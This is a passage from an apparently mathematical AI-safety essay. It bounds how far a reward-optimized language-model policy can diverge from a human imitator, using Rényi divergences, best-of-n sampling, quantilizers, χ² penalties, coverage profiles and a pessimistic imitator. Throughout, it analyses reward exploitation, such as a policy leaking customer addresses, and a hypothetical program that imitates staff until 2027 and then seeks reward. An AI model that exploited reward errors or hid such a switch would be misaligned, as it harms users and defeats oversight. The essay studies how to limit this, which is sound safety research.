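$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ln\frac{I}{H}\right]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)}{\alpha-1}+D_\alpha(I\,\|\,H).$$

The left side is the term in the change-of-measure identity that had no bound. Adding KL(P‖I) to both sides completes the derivation.

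The average of e^{s·ln(I/H)} over the imitator's replies, for some s above 0, is an exponential moment of ln(I/H), while KL(I‖H) is the plain average of ln(I/H). An event to which the imitator gives probability q adds q·ln(I/H) to the plain average, which can be tiny even when ln(I/H) is huge. The same event adds q·e^{s·ln(I/H)} to the exponential moment, which is large whenever s·ln(I/H) exceeds ln(1/q). The event's effect on the exponential moment therefore depends on how the imitator's error compares with ln(1/q), the logarithm of the event's rarity. KL(P‖I) also grows with ln(1/q) when the policy makes the event common.

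In the earlier example of two gaps in chain order, people cause an event e^(−500) times as often as the imitator does. KL(I‖H) was only 0.050 nats, but D_2(I‖H) is about 491 nats. The divergence is much smaller at an order closer to 1, with D_{1.01}(I‖H) at 1.46 nats. Although the factor α/(α − 1) is then 101, the bound on KL(P‖H) is 5.12 nats, compared with an actual value of 5.04.

### The running example

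In the running example, the imitator reveals a customer's address once in 10,000 replies and the staff do so once in a billion. D_2(I‖H) is therefore ln(10⁻⁸/10⁻⁹ + 0.9998), or 2.40 nats. With a 5-nat limit on KL(P‖I), the bound on KL(P‖H) is 2 × 5 + 2.40, or 12.4 nats, and the reward-seeking policy reaches 12.1. The bound using D_∞ is 5 + 11.5, or 16.5 nats. The table repeats the comparison for the other limits, and its last column gives the Rényi order at which the bound equals the actual value.

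| Limit on KL(P‖I) | Actual KL(P‖H) | Bound from D_2 | Bound from D_∞ | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 2.60 | 11.6 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 2.79 | 4.40 | 12.5 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 16.5 | 1.84 |
| 9.21 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 20.7 | ∞ |

The bound is exact at some order here because the reward-seeking policy raises the probability of A and scales everything else down in proportion. This makes the policy equal to the imitator reweighted by a power of I/H, for which the Donsker–Varadhan formula holds with equality. A developer who knew D_α(I‖H) at every order could pick the best order for each limit, but one with a guarantee at a single order has to accept some looseness. At order 2, the bound is loosest when the policy has barely moved from the imitator. Even if P equals I, the bound from D_2 is 2.40 nats, while KL(I‖H) is 0.001.

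Chewi and Wibisono (2026), in *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information*, prove a substitute that does shrink to KL(I‖H):

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,H)\le\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)+\mathrm{KL}(I\,\|\,H)+\big(2+D_2(I\,\|\,H)\big)\sqrt{e^{D_2(P\|I)}-1}.$$

The last term vanishes as P approaches I. If optimization only doubles the rate of leaked addresses, from one to two in 10,000, this bound is 0.045 nats, while the bound from D_2 above is still 2.40. But the square root involves D_2(P‖I), which grows sharply as the policy makes a rare event more likely. For the policy in the table's first row, which is only 0.1 nats from the imitator, this bound is about 10 nats instead of 2.60. It is better suited to Chewi and Wibisono's problem, in which an approximate step of an algorithm stays very close to the exact step, than to reward optimization.

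A valid bound can be too large to guarantee any safety. A policy within 12.4 nats of the staff can still reveal an address in 63% of its replies. But the developer does get a valid figure to use instead of the misleading sum of the two KL divergences.

### Gaussians again, and heavy tails

For Gaussians with equal variance, Mironov gives D_α(I‖H) = α·μ²/(2σ²), where μ is the distance between the means. This is α times KL(I‖H). Substituting it into the bound and choosing the best α gives

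$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,H)\le\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(I\,\|\,H)}\right)^2.$$

This is the relaxed triangle inequality we found earlier for three Gaussians of equal variance, but now only the human and imitator distributions have to be Gaussian. The policy can be any distribution, including one with a small spike of probability far out in the tail, which the earlier argument excluded by assumption.

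The inequality gives no finite bound for the earlier imitator with density e^(−2|x|) when H is Gaussian. Under that imitator, large values of ln(I/H) are too common for any exponential moment to be finite, so D_α(I‖H) is infinite at every order above 1.

The same condition explains a result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which treats the measured reward as true utility plus an error and asks whether a small KL(P‖I) keeps the error from dominating. With g = s·reward, the Donsker–Varadhan formula bounds the policy's average reward by (KL(P‖I) + ln E_I[e^{s·reward}])/s. If the exponential moment is finite for some s above 0, a limit on KL(P‖I) also limits the average reward. No exponential moment is finite if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above x under the imitator shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t above 0.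 A policy can then give rewards above x a total probability of c/x, which raises the average by about c and makes KL(P‖I) roughly (c/x)·ln(1/I(reward above x)). This divergence tends to zero as x grows, because the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive multiple of x. So a policy can have an arbitrarily high average measured reward and almost no divergence from the imitator. If true utility has light tails, the same formula keeps its average near the imitator's, so almost all of the gain is error.

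The theorem shows that such policies exist, but as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that training finds them. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, built on networks with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards of 16,000 texts written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Tests of the larger reward model on 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous but compatible with light tails. A direct search for high-reward strings found only ones so improbable that using the best of them 1% of the time would raise the divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. This is mild evidence of light tails, since the models were small and a search can't cover every string. Light tails also don't rule out the running example, in which the reward never exceeds 1. The problem there comes from the imitator's error, so examining the reward function's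 tails wouldn't reveal it.

### What a Rényi limit does to a single event

So far the optimization limit has been a KL limit. If a developer limits D_α(P‖I) instead, the probability of any event A obeys the probability-preservation inequality:

$$P(A)\le\left(e^{D_\alpha(P\|I)}\,I(A)\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

Mironov traces this inequality to lattice cryptography, where cryptographers can use it to show that an attack that almost never succeeds under one distribution also rarely succeeds under a nearby one. The bound follows from the data-processing inequality. If we record only whether A occurred, the sum inside the Rényi divergence contains the term P(A)^α·I(A)^{1−α}, which is therefore at most e^{(α−1)·D_α(P‖I)}. Solving for P(A) gives the bound.

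Mironov works out the case of order 10 with a divergence of at most 0.1 in either direction:

| Original probability | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.419 | 0.586 |
| 0.001 | 0.00042 | 0.00218 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000000195 | 0.00000436 |

If only D_10(P‖I) is limited, only the last column applies, because the lower values depend on D_10(I‖P). The allowed relative change grows as the event becomes rarer. A max-divergence limit of 0.1 would let any event's probability rise by up to 11%, while under the D_10 limit the one-in-a-million event can become more than four times as likely. A KL limit of 0.1 nats is far looser and would let the policy cause that event in about 1.2% of its replies. In the running example, the policy could reveal an address in 0.027% of replies under the D_10 limit and 2.3% under the KL limit.

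The inequality isn't tight for small divergences, which Mironov lists as an open problem. Even when P equals I, the upper bound at order 10 for a one-in-a-million event is four in a million. A lower α makes the divergence smaller but also brings the exponent (α − 1)/α closer to zero, which loosens the bound.

The inequality also applies to the imitation gap. With D_2(I‖H) = 2.40 and a human rate of one in a billion, the imitator's rate is at most 1.05 in 10,000, only slightly above its actual rate. A Rényi guarantee therefore limits how often the imitator can do what people rarely do. But at order 2, a guarantee of a few nats still allows a 100,000-fold increase.

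### Adding Rényi divergence over steps

The KL chain rule averages per-token divergences over beginnings, so a large disagreement after a rare beginning adds little to KL(I‖H), though it can add a lot to a Rényi divergence of order above 1.

Take a reply of two steps, x and then y. The sum inside the Rényi divergence factors as

$$\sum_{x,y}I(x,y)^{\alpha}H(x,y)^{1-\alpha}=\sum_x I(x)^{\alpha}H(x)^{1-\alpha}\left[\sum_y I(y\mid x)^{\alpha}H(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}\right].$$

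If the divergence at the second step is at most ε₂ for every possible x, the bracket is at most e^{(α−1)ε₂}, which factors out of the sum. If the first step's divergence is at most ε₁, the total is at most ε₁ + ε₂. Mironov proves this rule for private algorithms whose later steps depend on earlier results. As Altschuler and Chewi put it, the expectation in the KL chain rule becomes a supremum, the largest value over all x.

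Averaging the second step's divergence over beginnings can understate the total Rényi divergence. Suppose that the staff and the imitator both open 1% of their replies with "Dear neighbor" and write identically after any other opening. After "Dear neighbor", the imitator always quotes the neighbor's address, and the staff do so once in 10,000 times. The first step has no divergence. At the second step, D_2(I‖H) is ln(10,000), or 9.21 nats, after "Dear neighbor" and zero after the other openings, for an average of 0.092. This average is the correct total for KL, but the total D_2 is ln(0.99 + 0.01 × 10,000), or 4.61 nats, which is fifty times the average. The rule with the supremum gives 9.21 nats, a valid but loose bound.

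No fixed correction factor would make the averaging rule valid. If both give the opening a probability of one in a million, and the staff quote the address after it one time in a trillion, the average falls to 0.00003 nats while D_2 for the whole reply rises to 13.8.

At orders below 1, averaging can fail in the opposite way, by overstating the divergence. Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar (2026), in *Distribution-Dependent Improvements of McDiarmid's Inequality via Rényi Divergence*, compare a source that flips n fair coins with one that usually does the same but, with some fixed probability, reports heads n times. Suppose that probability is 10%. Once a run of heads is long enough to identify the second source, each further coin adds ln 2 to the divergence after that run, or about 0.07 nats on average over all beginnings. The KL divergence from the second source to the first is 6.6 nats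 for 100 coins and keeps growing with n. D_½ stays near 0.105 nats for any number of coins, because the two sources still behave identically 90% of the time and an order below 1 gives little weight to the enormous probability ratio on the all-heads sequence.

A transport inequality bounds how often matched samples from two sources must differ at each position. Esposito and colleagues use the example to show that no such inequality holds for Rényi orders between 0 and 1 with a constant that works for every n. The usual proof for KL works coin by coin and adds up the steps with the chain rule. An averaging rule that was correct up to a constant factor would make that proof work at these orders too, so no such rule exists there. The composition bound needs orders above 1, where the two-step example is the relevant one.

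To keep D_2(I‖H) below 2.40 for a 400-token reply, a developer could require at most 0.006 nats per token, but because of the supremum, the requirement would have to hold after every beginning the imitator might produce. The developer can enforce such a requirement on D_α(P‖I), because both P and I are available at every token. The program in the silent-teacher experiment already mixed the agent's distribution with the imitator's to meet a KL limit, and a similar program could meet a Rényi limit after any beginning. Nobody can enforce a limit on D_α(I‖H) this way, because H is unknown.

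### Likelihood training leaves this divergence uncontrolled

Likelihood training controls KL(H‖I), but a small KL(H‖I) does not bound D_α(I‖H), which measures overestimation. If people never did A in the running example, KL(H‖I) would still be 0.0001 nats and D_α(I‖H) would be infinite for every α above 1.

Exchanging H and P in the inequality gives KL(H‖P) ≤ α/(α − 1)·KL(H‖I) + D_α(I‖P). This bound uses KL(H‖I), the direction that likelihood training controls. But a policy with a small KL(H‖P) can still do things that people almost never do, as the policy that leaked addresses showed.

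A developer could not measure D_α(I‖H) directly by collecting more human data. For α = 2, the sum inside the divergence is the average of (I/H)² over human replies. In the running example this average is 11, and replies in A contribute 10 of that. These replies are too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary size, so the developer would estimate an average of about 1, and so a D_2 of about zero. Even this estimate assumes that the developer could calculate H(x) for each reply. A bound on D_α(I‖H) therefore has to come from how the imitator is built. For example, some imitators are designed to limit how far they can overestimate the probability of any human action.

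## Capping the probability ratio with best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

A developer who cannot bound how much the imitator overestimates an outcome's probability can put the stricter limit on the optimization instead. Both P and I are available during optimization, so the developer can ensure that P gives no outcome more than a fixed multiple of its probability under I. Two simple selection procedures, best-of-n sampling and quantilizers, do this without further training.

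### Selecting from the imitator's own replies

In best-of-n sampling, the imitator writes n replies independently, the reward function scores them, and the system sends the one with the highest score. P is the distribution of the replies it sends. The system can send a reply in A only if at least one of the n replies is in A, so

$$P(A)\le 1-(1-I(A))^n\le n\,I(A).$$

This holds for every event and every reward function, however faulty. Applied to single replies, it gives D_∞(P‖I) ≤ ln n.

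The KL divergence is smaller than that. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers give as its exact value. If the imitator flips a fair coin and heads scores higher, KL(P‖I) never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every reply is so improbable that the imitator is unlikely to write the same one twice in n attempts, as is usual for long text. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to every Rényi order. For n = 16, the bound is 1.84 nats for KL and 2.11 nats at order 2, and it approaches ln 16, or 2.77 nats, as the order grows.

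A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, samples from the imitator conditioned on the reply being in the top fraction q by score. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a closed form in which each reply x above the threshold has probability I(x)/q, and replies tied at the threshold share the remaining probability in proportion to I. No reply's probability exceeds I(x)/q, so D_∞(P‖I) is at most ln(1/q).

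The quantilizer has the highest average score of any policy within this cap, because it raises the probability of the best replies as far as the cap allows before it includes any others. Best-of-16 therefore can't have a higher average score than a quantilizer with q = 1/16. A developer can approximate this quantilizer by drawing 1,600 replies from the imitator and sending one at random from the best 100, which also keeps each reply's probability within 16 times the imitator's.

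*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random pick is very likely to be safe even if we can't vouch for any particular apple, but a determined search for an extreme apple might find the rotten one. The essay also raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. Here the heap comes from imitation, so the bound has to include the imitator's errors.

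### Combining the cap with an imitation gap

The imitator's probability of A exceeds the staff's by at most TV(I,H), which gives

$$P(A)\le n\,I(A)\le n\,\big(H(A)+\mathrm{TV}(I,H)\big).$$

A cap on the optimization therefore combines with a total variation bound on the imitation, which a small KL(H‖I) supplies.

In the running example, the imitator reveals a customer's address once in 10,000 replies. Best-of-16 can raise this to at most 0.0016, or one reply in 625, even if the reward function puts such replies above everything else. Its KL divergence from the imitator is at most 1.84 nats. Another policy with a KL divergence of 1.84 nats could reveal an address in 26% of its replies, over 160 times as often. The form of the constraint matters more here than the number of nats, and the difference grows for rarer events:

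| Imitator's rate of A | Largest P(A), best-of-16 | Largest P(A), KL limit of 1.84 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.149 | 0.55 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0016 | 0.26 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000016 | 0.17 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000000016 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the imitator matches the staff perfectly, but the KL limit would still let the policy reveal an address in a tenth of its replies. The same pattern holds for larger n. Best-of-400 has a KL divergence of up to 5 nats and can raise A to 3.9%, compared with 61.5% for the reward-seeking policy at that limit.

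How tight the bound is depends on how the developer bounds the imitator's error. In the running example, KL(H‖I) is 0.0001 nats. Pinsker's inequality then gives a TV of at most 0.0071, and multiplying by n = 16 gives a weak bound of 0.113. For an event that people never cause, the earlier bound on single events is much tighter. I(A) is at most about KL(H‖I), so P(A) is at most about n·KL(H‖I), which is 0.0016.

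This bound shrinks in proportion to the imitation gap, whereas the bound from a KL limit shrinks only with the gap's logarithm. To keep P(A) below one in a million, the imitator's rate of A must be below about 6 in 100 million with best-of-16, but below about e^(−1,800,000) with a KL limit of 1.84 nats.

### Factors multiply and remainders add

Both steps of this argument are cases of one divergence, which researchers call E_γ or the hockey-stick divergence:

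$$E_\gamma(P\,\|\,Q)=\sup_A\big[P(A)-\gamma\,Q(A)\big]\qquad(\gamma\ge 1).$$

If the hockey-stick divergence E_γ(P‖Q) is at most ε, then P(A) is at most γ·Q(A) + ε for every event A. We call γ the factor and ε the remainder. E_1 is total variation, and if the ratio P/Q never exceeds n, then E_n is zero. *Hockey stick f-divergences* (2026) shows how to build other divergences, including KL, by combining values of E_γ at different γ.

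Suppose that P(A) ≤ γ₁·I(A) + ε₁ and I(A) ≤ γ₂·H(A) + ε₂ for every event. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives P(A) ≤ γ₁γ₂·H(A) + ε₁ + γ₁ε₂, or, in the notation of *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015),

$$E_{\gamma_1\gamma_2}(P\,\|\,H)\le E_{\gamma_1}(P\,\|\,I)+\gamma_1\,E_{\gamma_2}(I\,\|\,H).$$

Chaining the two bounds multiplies their factors. The remainders add, but the imitation remainder is first multiplied by the first factor. Setting both factors to 1 gives the triangle inequality for total variation.

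A policy produced by training instead of selection may exceed the cap on some replies, and the remainder ε₁ allows for this. The developer can sample replies from the policy and count how many have P/I above 16. The true share of such replies is an upper bound on E_16(P‖I). If 1,000 samples contain none, the true share is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. In the running example, the policy's rate of A is then at most about 0.3% + 0.16%. This bound is looser than the one for best-of-16 but needs no assumption about how training went.

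A ratio cap can also bound KL(P‖H), which a KL limit on the optimization could not do together with a small KL(I‖H). The unbounded term in the change-of-measure identity was the average of ln(I/H) over the policy's replies. Since P is at most n·I, that average is at most n times the sum of I·ln(I/H) over the replies that the imitator overestimates. The remaining replies lower KL(I‖H) by no more than TV(I,H), because ln(H/I) is at most H/I − 1. Therefore

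$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,H)\le\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)+n\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(I\,\|\,H)+\mathrm{TV}(I,H)\big).$$

For best-of-16 in the running example, this is 1.85 nats. In the earlier example where people cause an event e^(−500) times as often as the imitator does, it is 2.6 nats, and it doesn't grow if the event becomes rarer while the imitation gap stays the same. A cap and a bound on KL(I‖H) therefore together give a bound on KL(P‖H). With only a bound on KL(H‖I), KL(P‖H) can still be infinite, as in the earlier counterexample, in which case only the bounds on events still hold.

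### Selecting more than once

The cap of n applies to one selection. A developer can also apply best-of-n to blocks of text, choosing the best continuation before the imitator writes the next block. Beirami and colleagues say that this generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with an n ten times smaller. But the caps multiply across blocks, so choosing the best of 4 for each of ten blocks allows a ratio of up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, over the whole reply.

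Factors also multiply over the replies in a long conversation. In Cohen and colleagues' theorem, a switch to reward-seeking that takes Δ bits to describe needs a ratio of at most 2^Δ. Each best-of-16 selection can add 4 bits, so 250 selections could provide enough for a 1,000-bit switch. At every reply, the bound P(A) ≤ 16·I(A) still holds given the conversation so far. But earlier selections may have led to an unusual conversation in which the imitator itself gives A a high probability, much as Mixtral came to predict silence after a few silent turns.

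### Between a KL penalty and a cap

*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* (Taylor, writing as jessicata, 2016) proposes a family of objectives that connects the two kinds of constraint. The agent chooses P to maximize its average score minus γ·D_α(P‖Q), where Q is a base distribution such as an estimate of human behavior and γ is now the strength of the penalty. At α = 1 the solution is the usual KL-penalized policy. At α = ∞ it is a quantilizer whose fraction q depends on γ and the scores. Values of α between 1 and ∞ give intermediate policies.

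Orders below 1 barely constrain the optimizer. As a commenter on the post pointed out, at order 0 a policy can put nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring action and spread the small remainder over every other action to which Q gives nonzero probability, without any penalty.

To see what the order changes, we can hold the limit on D_α(P‖I) at 2.77 nats, the max-divergence of best-of-16, and calculate how often the policy could reveal an address:

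| Order α | Largest P(A) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.0030 |
| ∞ | 0.0016 |

Most of the improvement comes between orders 1 and 2. Recent work on reward optimization has concentrated on order 2, in the form of the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (P/I − 1)² over the imitator's replies. It equals (e^{D_2(P‖I)} − 1)/2, so it is small exactly when D_2 is small. (Some authors leave out the factor of one half.)

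*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in its reward function. Developers fit the reward function to replies from the imitator, so its average squared error over those replies may be small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error over the policy's replies is at most the square root of the product of that squared error and e^{D_2(P‖I)}. A χ² penalty limits e^{D_2(P‖I)}, and so limits how much accuracy the reward function can lose on the policy's replies.

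With a χ² penalty of strength β, the optimal policy is

$$P(x)=I(x)\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{r(x)-c}{\beta}\right),$$

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio P/I grows linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most 1 + 1/β, while a KL penalty of the same strength allows up to e^{1/β}. At β = 0.1 these are 11 and about 22,000. With a reward of 1 for leaking an address and 0 otherwise, the χ² penalty gives lower rates of A than the KL penalty did:

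| Penalty strength | P(A), KL penalty | P(A), χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00027 | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1033 | 0.615 | 0.0011 |
| 0.05 | 0.99998 | 0.0021 |

The sudden jump under the KL penalty doesn't occur here, so a developer who sets the strength slightly too low doesn't get a completely different policy. But the cap requires bounded rewards, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A fixed limit on the χ² divergence is also weaker than a cap, as the order-2 row of the previous table shows.

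Huang, Zhan and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses a mixture of χ² and KL penalties, which keeps the ratio P/I below a constant multiple of 1 + 1/β. The algorithm changes one line of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a policy on people's choices between replies without fitting a separate reward function. It replaces the logarithm of P/I with the sum of P/I and its logarithm.

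In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply the χ² penalty to selection among finished replies. In best-of-n, the number n sets both the amount of computation and the cap on the probability ratio. Drawing more replies makes it more likely that they include a good one, but also that they include a bad one with a mistakenly high score. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that the loss from these mistaken scores can grow like √n times the reward function's typical error. In one of their tests, on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell.

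Their method draws n replies to estimate c, then goes through a fresh set and accepts each reply with probability proportional to max(0, (r − c)/β). The strength β now sets the cap, and a larger n only brings the output closer to the intended distribution. They prove a guarantee on true reward that doesn't deteriorate as n grows. In the running example, a developer could therefore use more computation without making leaks more common, once n is large enough for a good approximation.

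*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyzes KL penalties that developers estimate from samples and clip. Clipping the penalty's log-ratio at a maximum would not cap P/I, because once a reply reached the maximum, the policy could raise that reply's probability further without increasing its clipped log-ratio. A developer who wants a cap has to impose it on the policy itself.

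### Rare successes and the coverage profile

A cap on the probability ratio limits rare successes as well as rare failures. In the same post, Taylor imagines a person and an AI system who can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but by different methods. The system can't use the person's method, so when it imitates the person filling in a grid, it usually gets the puzzle wrong. A quantilizer based on this imitation will also rarely solve the puzzle, unless the penalty is very weak. If the imitator succeeds once in a million attempts, best-of-16 succeeds at most 16 times in a million, while a policy with a KL divergence of 1.84 nats could succeed 17% of the time. These numbers come from the third row of the first table, with success in place of a leaked address.

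Lower orders let the system solve the puzzle but, as she notes, give little assurance that it does so as a person would. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is skeptical of limiting optimization in general. It expects a significant loss of performance, because the limit restricts all of an agent's planning, and does not consider the safety benefit worth that loss. The objection is strongest for tasks beyond the imitator's abilities. If the imitator already produces a good reply once in ten attempts and the reward function can recognize it, best-of-16 finds one 81% of the time.

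How often a system will be in the second position depends on whether the imitator gives good replies enough probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(H\,\|\,I)=\Pr_{x\sim H}\left[\frac{H(x)}{I(x)}\ge N\right].$$

The coverage profile at N is the share of human replies whose probability the imitator underestimates by a factor of N or more. Best-of-n provably does nearly as well as a target policy when n is a modest multiple of N and the imitator underestimates few of the target's replies by that factor. Conversely, for any n, best-of-n falls short of the target for some reward function by at least half of the target's coverage profile at 2n.

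Coverage has a chain rule of its own. For a target policy T,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{MN}(T\,\|\,I)\le\mathrm{Cov}_M(T\,\|\,H)+M\,\mathrm{Cov}_N(H\,\|\,I).$$

If T/I is above MN for some reply, then either T/H is above M or H/I is above N, and replies where only the second holds are at most M times as common under T as under H. For example, if people solve a problem 10% of the time and the imitator badly underestimates a share ε of their replies, the loss on that problem is at most about 10ε. The factors multiply and the remainders add, as they did for E_γ. *Resolvability in Eγ with Applications to Lossy Compression and Wiretap Channels* (2015) notes that E_γ obeys the data-processing inequality, whereas the share of replies whose ratio exceeds a threshold can grow when we merge or discard details of the replies.

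Chen and colleagues' main result is that likelihood training achieves good coverage with less data than it needs for a small KL(H‖I). Suppose people write a certain reply once in a million letters, and it doesn't appear among 100,000 training examples. An imitator that gives it zero probability has an infinite KL(H‖I), but its coverage profile is only one in a million at every N. The error in their general bound doesn't depend explicitly on reply length or the maximum of H/I, and part of it shrinks further as N grows. The bound assumes that some candidate model matches people exactly.

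They also trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. The final KL grew in proportion to the length of the path, while coverage did not change. In a second experiment, KL kept improving late in training while coverage got worse, because the model got better on the common type of graph and worse on a rare one. They designed both tasks to produce these effects, so the results show that coverage does not always track KL, but not how often this happens in large language models.

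Good coverage makes an imitator useful but does not make it safe to optimize. This is an inference from the definition of coverage, and Chen and colleagues do not claim it. The coverage profile averages over human replies, so it detects replies to which the imitator gives too little probability but can miss those to which it gives too much, such as a reply that leaks an address.

The vague model from the Welsh example, which mostly writes nonsense, shows how large the difference can be. It underestimates the probability of every staff reply by a factor of about 150, so its coverage profile is zero for any N above that. Best-of-1,000 would almost always select a good reply if the reward function were reliable, but it would select nonsense if the reward function favored some of it.

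A safety guarantee requires the profile with its arguments swapped, Cov_N(I‖H), which is the share of the imitator's replies whose probability it overestimates by a factor of N or more. In the running example, this share is 0.0001 at every N from 2 to 100,000, while Cov_N(H‖I) is zero. Likelihood training limits Cov_N(I‖H) only through total variation, so the faster convergence that Chen and colleagues prove does not carry over to it.

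## An imitator that never overestimates the human

Likelihood training does not prevent an imitator from giving some replies far more probability than people do, and optimization can exploit the excess. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that, with high probability, never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. When the imitator is uncertain, the human acts instead. When this holds, any upper bound on KL(P‖I) is also an upper bound on KL(P‖H).

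### Taking the lowest estimate

Like the Bayesian imitator described earlier, this one keeps a weighted list of candidate models of the demonstrator and updates the weights in the same way after each human action. It differs in how it turns the weights into behavior:

1. It ranks the models by weight. It retains a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
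2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any retained model gives it.
3. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it asks the human to choose the action.

Suppose the company's staff can answer a certain kind of letter, forward it to a colleague or offer a refund. The imitator has three candidate models of what they do, and α is 0.05:

| | Weight | Answer | Forward | Refund |
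|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model 3 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weighted average | | 0.617 | 0.338 | 0.045 |
| Lowest of models 1 and 2 | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

Model 1 ranks first, so it always stays. Model 2 has 39% of the combined weight of the first two models, so it stays too. Model 3 has only 1% of the total, which is below α, so the imitator drops it. The imitator then answers with probability 0.5, forwards with probability 0.3 and asks the staff with probability 0.2.

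If model 1 is correct, the staff never offer refunds for these letters. An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average and would offer one 4.5% of the time, while the pessimistic imitator never offers one on its own. If model 3 is correct, the imitator has dropped the correct model, and it answers 50% of the letters when the staff would answer 20%. Lowering α to 0.005 would keep model 3, but the lowest probabilities would then be 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so the imitator would ask 60% of the time.

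A dropped model can return. Suppose the imitator asks an employee, who offers a refund. Model 1 gave this action zero probability, so its weight falls to zero, leaving models 2 and 3 with 87% and 13% of the weight. The imitator retains both, and at the next such letter it asks with probability 0.5.

### Why the two guarantees compose

If H is among the retained models, the lowest probability for any action is at most H's. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so I(x) ≤ H(x) for every whole reply x as well. Then ln(P/H) is never larger than ln(P/I), and averaging over the policy's replies gives

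$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,H)\le\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I).$$

Cohen and colleagues offer this result as a fix for the failure they proved for ordinary Bayesian imitators. The term in the change-of-measure identity that had no bound can't be positive if I never exceeds H.

An imitator can satisfy I ≤ H without matching H exactly only if its reply probabilities sum to less than 1, with the leftover probability reserved for not acting. H sums to 1, so an imitator that must always act can't be below H on one reply without being above it on another.

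A weaker condition is enough for a slightly weaker bound. If I(x) ≤ c·H(x) for every reply, then ln(I/H) is at most ln c, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,H)\le\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)+\ln c.$$

This condition is the same as D_∞(I‖H) ≤ ln c, the limiting case of the Rényi bound. A developer who wants an imitator that always acts could rescale the pessimistic imitator's probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, dividing by 0.8 gives probabilities of 0.625, 0.375 and 0, so c is 1.25, which adds 0.22 nats to the bound. The per-token factors multiply over a reply, so if each of 400 tokens is overestimated by up to 1%, c could be as high as about 54, which adds 3.98 nats.

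The pessimistic imitator also handles the program that copies the staff until 2027 and then seeks reward. If α is small enough to retain both this program and the true model of the staff, the two disagree about nearly every reply from 2027. The lowest probability that any retained model gives each reply is then close to zero, so the imitator asks the staff to reply. Each human reply lowers the weight of the reward-seeking program. If α is larger and the imitator has already dropped that program, the program can't influence the prediction. In both cases, reward-seeking replies get no more probability than the staff give them, provided that the true model is still in the retained set.

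### What the guarantee requires

The true demonstrator must be on the list of candidates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda allow any countable list, such as all programs that run in time proportional to their input. They acknowledge that a computational model will never match a real demonstrator exactly, and leave approximate matches to later work.

The threshold α must also be small compared with w(H), the starting weight of the demonstrator's true model H. The imitator retains H at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w(H), so keeping the probability of failure to at most δ requires α to be at most δ·w(H). If H starts with a weight of 0.001 and the developer accepts a 1% risk of failure, α can be at most 0.00001.

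The imitator always retains every model whose weight is at least α, because the combined weight it is compared against never exceeds 1. H's weight can fall below α only if the weighted average of all the models gives the human's actions more than w(H)/α times the probability that H gives them. Because the actions come from H, the chance that any fixed rival prediction ever gives them F times the probability that H does is at most 1/F. However, a developer who doesn't know H doesn't know w(H) either, and the paper gives no general advice on estimating it.

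### How often the imitator asks

An imitator that always asked would never overestimate anyone, so the guarantee is useful only if questions become rare. Let θ_t be the probability of asking at step t, and K the number of possible actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\theta_t^3\right]\le\frac{K}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w(H)}+12\right).$$

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must tend to zero, but the questions need not stop. If θ_t fell like t^(−0.4), the sum of its cubes would be finite but the expected number of questions would be infinite.

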